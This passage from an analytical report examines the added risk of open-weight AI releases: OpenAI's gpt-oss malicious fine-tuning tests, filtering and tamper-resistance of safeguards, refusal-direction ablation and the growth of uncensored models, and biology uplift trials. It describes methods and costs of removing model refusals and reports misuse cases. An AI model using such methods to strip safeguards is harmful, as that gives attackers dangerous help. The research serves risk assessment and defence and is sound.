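| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80%, not reached | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54%, not reached | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
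| Long answers about biological threats | About 20%, passed | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4%, not reached | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | Not given as an average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

The one-point lead over o3 is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished model, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mostly describes the released one and ranks o3 first on that test. Zhang puts o3 ahead by 1.2 points. Differences this small are weak evidence either way, since some of the tests had margins of error several points wide.

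Training for hacking achieved less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and compared the outcome only with o3. On professional-level puzzles the model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and according to the model card it finished 3 percentage points behind o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without help. Most failures happened for reasons that had little to do with hacking knowledge, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. The researchers estimated that 367 tries per puzzle would bring the success rate to 75%. An attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but doing so on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

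Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier, and said that the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. When they presented the work at a 2026 conference, they instead said the results had led them to believe that the net new harm from the release was limited. This claim is stronger than the experiments support on their own. The experiments measured ability on tests, and estimating harm also requires estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack, which the study did not make.

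The baseline also changed during OpenAI's evaluation. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio treated as the most capable open model available, and the specially trained gpt-oss generally performed better. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with its own model on biology. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so the evidence for this came from OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks earlier, it would have looked like a somewhat larger advance over existing open models.

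### When nobody tested the comparison models

OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the malicious training it gave gpt-oss, and it tested most of them without web browsing. This can make gpt-oss look more capable relative to them than it is, so the comparison errs on the side of caution when used to judge added risk. Suppose a rival model scores 40 as released and would score 50 after the same training, while gpt-oss scores 48 after training. OpenAI's method would show an advance of 8 points where there is none. Wallace and colleagues noted that they were underestimating the worst the other models could do, and took this as a reason for more confidence in their conclusion.

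But the same gap in the evidence is bad news about the total. Let *M* be the dangerous ability of the best open model already out, and *m* the ability of the new one, both measured after an attacker has done their worst. The release raises the best ability available to attackers by

max(0, *m* − *M*)

This is zero whenever *m* is no greater than *M*, whether *M* is trivial or catastrophic. A developer can therefore show that a release adds nothing without learning whether the existing situation is tolerable. In this case, nobody had measured *M* properly. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such training tests reported before release. If Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking could have reached a dangerous level of capability after the same training, OpenAI's study would not have detected it.

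OpenAI still had good reason to include those models in the baseline. Attackers can download a model whether or not its developer tested it, so leaving them out would have overstated what gpt-oss added. But showing that a model adds little doesn't show that releasing it is acceptable. If one developer publishes a model without checking it, and a second cites that model to justify releasing an equally capable one, the least careful company has set the standard for both. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel described the conditions for this in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a week before the gpt-oss release. They found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish weights, so one company could freely release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to open.

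OpenAI's second argument did not depend on other open models. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model has "High" ability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below this level even after the malicious training. The comparison with other open models has no fixed limit of this kind, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that baseline drift makes one necessary.

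Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI applied the limit, however. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the tests and asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. This matters because o3 served as the marker for what counts as below High. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert marks on three of four biology tests, missing only the one on errors in published protocols. It also fell short on the new troubleshooting test that OpenAI added for this study. OpenAI's judgement that o3 was safe enough to be the marker therefore depended heavily on how much weight it gave to these two tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

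In its review, METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. METR wrote under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but said this had not changed its conclusions.

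The review also left out attackers who benefit from retraining that someone else paid for. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own legitimate work and then publishes the result, which an attacker can download for free. People have already published versions with the refusals removed. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, hundreds of gpt-oss versions without safeguards have appeared since the release. The millions budgeted in OpenAI's scenario are what it might cost to push the model to its limit, which is a poor guide to what a later user has to pay.

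Biology test scores leave out other differences between models too, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. A model that is easier to run can attract attackers even if it is no more capable than its rivals, because attacks then take less money and effort overall. Frequent errors, on the other hand, may make a model of little use to a novice who cannot recognise them. The larger gpt-oss gave wrong answers 78% of the time on a set of short factual questions without web access.

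### Safeguards that survive retraining

The case for releasing gpt-oss, and for publishing much of the research on refusals, rests on the assumption that people can easily remove an open model's safeguards. That would no longer be true if open models had good tamper-resistant safeguards, which keep working after someone modifies the model. Attackers would then have no easy existing route to the model's dangerous abilities, so nearly all the harm from a newly published way of removing the safeguards would be additional to what they could already do. A researcher could not defend publishing the method by saying that fine-tuning already removes safeguards.

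One approach adds the resistance at the end of training, by teaching the model to refuse more durably or trying to make it forget a subject (unlearning), but the results have been poor. Developers often report that these defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Researchers measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small update of the weights. *Open Technical Problems* found that when other people attacked the defences, the strongest lasted several hundred steps and many failed within dozens. Models with the longer-lasting defences tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

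The other approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If a model was never trained on a subject, fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject. The best published result is from *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who removed text on dual-use biology before training. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, a newsletter article about the study, the filtered models scored close to random guessing on the relevant biology questions, and still scored well below an unfiltered model after the fine-tuning. Filtering did not reduce the models' general ability, and it increased the computation required by less than 1%.

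OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was much less encouraging. The company filtered out harmful material on biological and other weapons, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology. The results don't necessarily conflict. Halving several datasets still leaves a model plenty of biology to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject and accepted losing many harmless documents. Their models were also far smaller, at 6.9 billion weights, and it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, would need stricter filtering.

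*Open Technical Problems* suggests, from the evidence so far, that filtering works best when developers remove an entire scientific field, and less well against narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work against hacking, because the knowledge an attacker needs to exploit a flaw overlaps with what a defender needs to fix it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant textbook or paper. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects helped, but no defence they tested survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. This weakness becomes easier to exploit as more models come with web search. It may matter less than it seems, because human experts search better than novices and filtered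 models could likewise search worse for lack of knowledge, but nobody seems to have tested this on large models.

Ten thousand steps may not be a high barrier, since *Open Technical Problems* estimates that thousands of steps of fine-tuning might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In the earlier example of a strong model, where everything else in an attack cost $1,000, raising the cost of defeating the safeguards from nothing to $50 would reduce the number of attackers from 1,200 a year to about 1,143. Reducing it to 12 would require a cost of about $100,000. The main obstacle may be assembling the training data, which takes expertise. Wallace and colleagues thought that building some of their own biology datasets probably required more expertise than a novice would have. How much this deters attackers is unknown, and a single expert could remove the obstacle for everyone else by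 publishing a suitable dataset.

Even a perfect safeguard would protect only the models that have it. An attacker who cannot break into a new model can still use an old one, so the safeguard denies them only what the new model can do beyond the best unprotected model in circulation. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss, an open-weight model, more than 3 million times a month.

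## Activation steering and the removal of refusals

Researchers who publish a way of removing a model's refusals often defend it by pointing out that fine-tuning can already remove them. A much-cited example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one internal direction, and that anyone with the weights could switch it off. After the change, the largest model of each family stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its original score on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, though all of them did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness.

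In their ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues considered whether their work enabled new harms and noted that people already knew how to remove refusals by fine-tuning. Their method was simpler, because it could modify a 70-billion-parameter model with less than $5 of computing and needed no examples of harmful answers. They acknowledged that it slightly lowered the bar for misuse, but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing open models. They also warned that this risk might be fairly low in 2024 but could soon become significant as models improved.

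Few researchers weigh harms this openly, as Happe and Cito's audit of papers on hacking agents showed. But Arditi and colleagues supported their comparison with fine-tuning mainly by citing earlier work, and much of the relevant evidence appeared only after they had published.

### What fine-tuning already cost

Fine-tuning was the older route to removing refusals, and people in the field knew about it. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used it to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, puts the cost at under $200, and describes another team that needed only 100 chosen examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 answer nearly every request it had refused. Also in 2023, Qi and colleagues defeated the safeguards of a closed commercial model with ten harmful examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning.

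For someone who could already fine-tune, the new method saved less than $200 on a large model. The hypothetical $5 tool offered nearly the same saving, and it added almost no misuse with a weak model but a lot with a strong one.

The price of removing a model's refusals matters less than it seems, because someone has to do it only once. Everyone else can download the modified copy for free, whichever method its maker used. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for "uncensored" models, meaning those that have lost their safeguards or never had any. They found 42 released in April 2023 alone, more than a year before the refusal paper. People with no technical skill could therefore already download an uncensored model for free before the new method appeared. The method could help them only if it led to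 better uncensored models, or made them available sooner after each original model's release.

Other researchers were close to the same discovery. Arditi and colleagues mention two groups that had already weakened refusals by intervening inside a model, although the effects of one group's intervention on the model's other abilities were unclear. This suggests that the paper was only slightly ahead, perhaps by months. But Shevlane and Dafoe would not count this short lead in the paper's favour, because the other groups were researchers publishing their results rather than attackers working alone.

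### Data and expertise

The new method still requires a set of harmful requests, but not the harmful answers that fine-tuning usually needs. Those answers were not especially scarce. By March 2025, Lin and colleagues had found 559 public datasets for training uncensored models, 398 with harmful content and 161 with refusals removed, although some may be newer than the method. Qi and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken safeguards. Not needing harmful answers probably saved beginners some searching and some judgement about quality, but a lack of such data probably wasn't what had kept them out.

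The 2024 method changed the skills needed to remove refusals. Its users no longer had to know how to train a model, but they did have to know how to work with its internals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, reports that the job took working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free program reduced it to a single command. The skill required had probably started to fall before then, since the makers of 180 of the 548 models that Lin and colleagues attributed to the 2024 method credited one of six scripts that other people had shared.

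10a Labs counted roughly 640 people and groups making uncensored models before the program came out and more than 1,055 afterward. About half of the program's users published only one such model, compared with 69–75% of those who fine-tuned, so the program attracted more repeat producers as well as more beginners. Noam Schwartz, whose company sells safety testing, says in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that making these models used to be work for a senior employee at a leading AI lab, but now anyone with internet access and a roughly $400 laptop can do it.

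Removing the need for expertise did widen the group of users, but only about 17 months after the paper and through someone else's software. "Marginally lowers the bar" is a fairly accurate description of what the paper let a reader do in June 2024. Most of the change came from what other people built on the result, a possibility Arditi and colleagues did not discuss.

Some of the program's effect might have happened without it, because fine-tuning was getting easier too. Lin and colleagues found 451 uncensored models whose makers had used public tools that cut the time and computing needed for training. If nobody had known about the refusal direction, someone might have written an equally simple program for fine-tuning, though perhaps a year later or with worse models as the result. The size of the added risk depends on what would have happened in that case, which nobody can observe.

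### Did the method replace fine-tuning?

Several groups have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face since the paper appeared.

| Count by | Up to | Uncensored models | Made with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | 548 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Not counted separately |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | 54% of new originals in early 2026, from the automated program alone |
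| NPR | May 2026 | Not given | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |

These totals don't show how the number of models grew over time, because each group searched differently. Sokhansanj even found fewer models than Lin and colleagues had found six months earlier. NPR's count of 6,000 almost certainly includes compressed copies of the same models, since two months before, 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals made by any method.

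Even so, the balance clearly shifted toward the new method. In March 2025, models made by training or fine-tuning outnumbered those made with the new method by about three to one, partly because people had been fine-tuning for longer. By May 2026, according to research that NPR cites, models made with the new method outnumbered those made in other ways.

Most of the automated program's output seems to have added to what people were already making rather than replaced it. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. In November 2025, its first month, the program accounted for 132 originals, or 55.5% of the total. The other 106 or so were made by other means, and they alone exceeded the earlier monthly average for all methods.

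This calculation has weaknesses. Output may have been well above 89 a month just before the program appeared, in which case some people did switch. The 106 also include models made by hand with the new method, so fine-tuning itself may not have held steady. New open-weight models also give people new material to modify. Sokhansanj noticed that earlier jumps in the number of uncensored models tended to follow major releases, and that growth slowed in mid-2025, when fewer notable models came out. Still, it is hard to explain by new releases alone how the program went from nothing to more than half of all output within a month.

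### From modified models to harm

A larger supply of uncensored models adds to harm only if more people misuse them, or misuse them to greater effect. Download figures are a poor guide to either. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across his whole collection, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model from Alibaba. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer each day may be counted many times. The count also leaves out copies shared through other sites.

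Some of the largest download counts have little to do with removing refusals. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with nearly 20 million downloads, came from its developer without safeguards, and much of the rest of their top ten is similar. These downloads are therefore poor evidence of what refusal research has done, because most are of models that never had refusals to remove.

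In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 modified models complied with an average of 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. But a model that complies may still be bad at the task. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which abliteration, as this way of removing refusals is commonly called, raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but its score on a security task only from 46% to 50%. The models people modify are also mostly small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on an ordinary laptop. Such a model may be enough to write abusive messages or sexual fiction, but it is far less capable than the strongest models in biology or hacking.

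Software built on the models gives a better idea of how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 public projects that used or recommended an uncensored model and classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious. That category is broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards. A language model classified the projects, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement.

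The timing of these projects is more informative than their total number. New ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated program. It coincided with software that made models easier to install and run at home. Apparently, the difficulty of running an uncensored model had held back people who wanted to build on one more than the shortage of such models had. In the cost model, *r* was falling while *b* was already close to zero. Of all the evidence since 2024, this is the most favourable to Arditi and colleagues, because it suggests that most users were not waiting for an easier way to remove refusals.

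Direct evidence of misuse is anecdotal. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended the automated program to another who wanted help with scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell. The models also have legitimate users. Security researchers study attacks with them, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

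In April 2026, NCITE (2026), a US research consortium on counterterrorism, let members of Congress ask uncensored models about attacks and explosives, and the models gave detailed replies. Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, said he was frightened by how readily available the material was. A demonstration like this shows that the models will answer such questions. To show uplift, the organisers would also have had to compare the replies with what the same members could learn in the same time from a search engine, a jailbroken chatbot or an uncensored model from 2023.

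The developer of the automated program told NPR that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, "power structures" will be locked in forever. His defense is about who should have unrestricted models, so it would apply even if the program added a great deal of risk.

### The same defence for a better method

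*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, July 2026) presented a faster way to find what governs refusal inside a model, including in models that reason at length before answering. Its impact statement follows the 2024 one almost word for word. It repeats the points about fine-tuning and the claim that the method needs no harmful answers, and concludes that the method "does not alter the risk profile" of open models. The 2024 conclusion had included the word "substantially", which the new statement drops. It also omits the admission that the work makes refusals easier to remove and the warning that better models could change the conclusion.

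The borrowed reasoning fits the new method badly. Unlike fine-tuning, the 2024 method already worked without examples of harmful answers, so this advantage was not new in 2026. Winninger's method added speed and, on some models, effectiveness. It took seconds on a gaming laptop, while a rival method took hours. On one reasoning model with 8 billion weights, the 2024 method produced harmful answers to 7% of test requests and the new one to 73%. On a larger model in the same family, the figures were 6% and 19%.

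The new method adds a lot over the 2024 method on at least one model. It may add nothing over fine-tuning, which is the comparison Winninger chose. Fine-tuning would probably have worked on these models, since OpenAI had trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, although OpenAI had far more expertise and computing power than a hobbyist. Winninger's conclusion may well be correct, but the paper lacks the evidence for it because it did not test fine-tuning on these models.

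Using fine-tuning as the baseline every time creates a more general problem. If fine-tuning counts as a substitute whenever it can do the job at all, no improvement to any other method will ever count as added risk, however much time or skill it saves. A substitute has to take the same attacker about as little time, skill and money, so someone has to keep measuring what both methods require. Arditi and colleagues did at least report a price.

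By contrast, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues acknowledged in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) that others could misuse similar techniques to suppress refusals, and did not argue that attackers had alternatives. As mitigations, they cited their focus on analysis rather than deployment, their use of established safety tests, and the limits they had pointed out in the technique. They also published their code. In their experiments, one intervention overturned 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model.

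These mitigations do little to stop a misuser, who can ignore the analysis and use the intervention. But Joad and colleagues made no empirical claim without checking it. They could probably have argued that the 2024 method was already public and that theirs added little to it. Readers would have to work out from the results whether that is true.

### Weakening safeguards by accident

Safeguards can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. Developers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and steering can have the same effect.

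Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a developer might reasonably want to steer a model away from doing so. Joad and colleagues removed the activation direction associated with these mistaken refusals from three models, then tested each model on requests that it should refuse and previously had. One model stopped refusing 73.5% of them, another 32.9%, and the third only 4%.

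Their explanation is that different kinds of refusal draw on many of the same internal features, even though the directions for them differ. A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because it is incomplete, or because the model can't do what the user wants.

As a control, Winninger removed random directions that had no known connection with refusal. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, this raised the share of harmful answers from 22% to 45%. In models with 8 and 14 billion weights, even removing ten random directions did not change the refusal rate. Small models therefore seem more fragile, but the comparison covers only one model family.

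The usual argument about substitutes assumes an attacker who compares routes and picks the easiest, so it doesn't cover a developer who weakens safeguards by accident. If a company steers its chatbot to be less fussy and weakens the safeguards without noticing, a customer can get help with a harmful request at no extra expense and without any skill, perhaps without knowing that anything has changed. Easy fine-tuning doesn't make this harm less likely, because that customer would never have used it. This can also happen to a closed model, because its developer has access to the internals. A paper that recommends steering for a harmless purpose may therefore add risk that its author would miss by thinking only about attackers. Testing refusals again after any steering would catch much of this weakening.

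### What defenders gained

Arditi and colleagues hoped that showing how fragile refusals are would inform policy. This benefit, like the harm, should be judged by how much it added. If everyone already knew that fine-tuning could remove refusals, policymakers already had most of the evidence they needed and learned little more from a second method. The explanation of how refusal works, however, had no substitute. Arditi and colleagues used it, for example, to study why certain strings of nonsense text make a model drop its refusals, and found that in one small model the text suppressed the refusal direction.

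The explanation also gave defenders something specific to train against, and Young reviews several attempts. One team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model while interfering with its refusal direction, which cut the success rate of such attacks from 53% to 10%. Another taught models to spread the refusal over a longer reply. Removing the refusal direction then lowered their refusal rate by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models. A third planted decoys that misled an automated attack and reduced its success rate from 88.7% to 18%.

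Defences of this kind tend to work best against the attack they were designed to stop. Young also cites a test in which removing the refusal direction still worked 79–98% of the time on models trained to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99% on a model with no defence. Models hardened against this removal may likewise remain vulnerable to fine-tuning, and an attacker who meets a defence against one method can switch to the other.

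Safety training at an earlier stage may hold up better. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared versions of a model given different kinds of safety training. Refusals were easiest to remove from the versions that had only learned to refuse. Versions whose developers had also filtered and rewritten the original training data kept some of their resistance. This fits the results on filtering out biology, where the protection also came from what the model originally learned. However, the study's model had only 1.7 billion weights.

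It is not clear whether any of these defences have reached the models people download. Young compared an earlier and a later release from each of five groups of open-weight models, giving every removal method the same limited budget. If developers had been adopting effective defences, the newer releases should have kept more of their refusals. After methods based on the refusal direction, the newer models refused between 1 point less and 37 points more often than the older ones, but only one of the five pairs showed an increase clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. With a different method, some newer models lost their refusals more easily than the older ones. Young did not test whether deliberate defences caused the differences.

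The comparison included models from 2026, such as Google's Gemma 4. Arditi and colleagues based their assessment of the risk of publishing on the models available in 2024, and said that better models could change that assessment. Methods derived from theirs still remove refusals from many of the better models released since, and nobody can take the paper back from the people who use it.

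## Measuring uplift in trials with people

In an uplift trial, some participants do a task with the model and others do the same task without it. This comparison was missing when members of Congress questioned uncensored models. Most published trials concern biology. One reason, which Anthropic gave in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), is that a virus could spread far beyond its first target, so a successful attack could be unusually severe.

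### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices, because the main fear is that AI will give dangerous skills to people who lack them. They then choose at random which participants get the model. In a large trial, this spreads talent and experience about evenly between the groups, so a difference in results probably comes from the AI, but in a trial of only ten people, one gifted participant can skew the result.

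The people without the model are the control group, and whatever they may use is the trial's baseline, usually the internet.

Nobody can let volunteers carry out an attack, so every trial uses a substitute task. Some researchers set written work, such as exam questions or a plan for a hypothetical attack, while others set harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Experts mark the written work, ideally without knowing which participants had access to the model. Participants always know whether they had access, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and this may affect how hard they try. Careful researchers register their main measure of success in advance so they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

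The same result can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 laboratory trial in which 55.3% of novices with only the internet grew cells successfully, compared with 68.8% of those who also had AI models. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, or 1.25 times as high, and its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about 1.8 times as high. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

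If the number of attempts stays the same, the added harm depends on the gain in percentage points. Out of 100 attempts, raising the chance of success from 1% to 5% produces four more successes, while raising it from 50% to 90% produces 40 more, even though the first is a fivefold increase and the second is less than twofold. The baseline also limits how large the ratio can be, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, notes that a fivefold uplift on 25% would come to 125%.

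The word "uplift" can mislead because it suggests that the AI helped. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for this reason. In one of the best-known trials, the people with AI did slightly worse than those without it.

### Two null results from early 2024

That trial was a role-playing exercise by the research organisation RAND, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three people each planned a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

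Four experts scored the plans for biology and four scored them for operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The final score was the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores (the square root of their product), so a plan had to do well on both to score highly. One team with a chatbot got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

Plans from the chatbot teams averaged 3.30 points, and plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time.

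A p-value doesn't show how large an effect the trial could have missed. For that, researchers use a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. RAND published the scores of all 12 plans, so anyone can work it out:

- The variance, a measure of spread, is 0.34 for the four internet-only scores and 0.99 for the eight chatbot scores.
- The standard error of the difference is √(0.34/4 + 0.99/8), or about 0.46 points.
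- With so few teams, the margin on each side is about 2.24 standard errors, or 1.03 points.
- The interval is therefore −0.22 ± 1.03, or from about −1.2 to +0.8 points.

The chatbots may have made the plans anywhere from more than a point worse to 0.8 points better. A 0.8-point gain would be enough to lift an average internet-only plan to the level of the best one. RAND would have needed roughly four times as many teams to halve the width of this interval, and the original 12 teams could already take up to 2,880 hours of work.

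Mouton and colleagues correctly reported no significant difference. They also suggested that language models did not substantially increase the risk, but this interval cannot support that claim. Their better evidence was that every plan was poor, with or without a chatbot. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, used the stronger reading as its title, though it also noted how much the results depended on who was in each team.

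Three extra teams showed how much that mattered. All three had a chatbot. Two of them had little experience of biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and came first with a score of 5.24, but it did well mainly because its members read the scientific literature closely. Its plan was also scored without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

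OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

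Experts who used GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts who didn't, and students who used it scored 0.25 points higher than students who didn't. The differences in completeness scores were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the difference in completeness may also have come from writing style, because chatbots write long answers, while people using a search engine don't always write down everything they find.

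OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but it also acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, which makes "at most" hard to justify. Elsewhere in its report, the company was more cautious, saying that the model might help experts find information about biological threats and that nobody knew how large a gain would have to be to matter.

Neither group of researchers could detect a benefit from the chatbots of 2023. Both studies became standard citations for the claim that AI adds little to biological risk, which goes beyond their results.

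### The planning trials behind Claude Opus 4

By 2025, planning exercises were giving different results. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors.

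Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against helping with such weapons. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop them, though it did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company describing the step as "precautionary and provisional".

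RAND's researchers treated the lack of a detectable effect as reassuring, while Anthropic later treated its inability to rule one out as a reason to act. This choice matters a great deal in small trials, which often can neither demonstrate an effect nor rule one out. When a trial is inconclusive in this way, a developer will add protections if it requires proof of safety to go without them, but not if it requires proof of uplift to add them.

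Anthropic presented its results as an update to RAND's and said that models had become substantially better since late 2023. Better models probably explain part of the difference in results, but RAND's teams also used ordinary chatbots that often refused to help, and they had seven weeks, compared with two days in Anthropic's trial. A short deadline can make AI look more useful, because people working without it run out of time before finding information they would eventually have found.

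Anthropic had also run a laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people followed basic procedures with or without Claude. The trial showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. A trial can detect little benefit from an AI model when the control group succeeds at nearly everything.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, had the opposite problem, because the work was so hard that hardly anyone finished it. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five harmless tasks modelled on part of the process of making a virus. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either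 group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

The preregistered main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). This interval is consistent with anything from the AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

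Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, at which 150 people would have been enough. At the rates they actually saw, they calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Its advantage at growing cells was just short of statistically significant among all participants, but was significant among those who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The second comparison is weaker evidence because leaving out the people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created.

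Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned. It estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site said in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gave it some confidence that there was no large effect. That is fair if "large" means fivefold, but the result doesn't exclude a doubling.

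### Novices at the computer

The AI advantage was much clearer in a trial by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of problems. They also beat biologists working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

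The researchers summarise the gain as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Even the low end of the interval is a substantial improvement.

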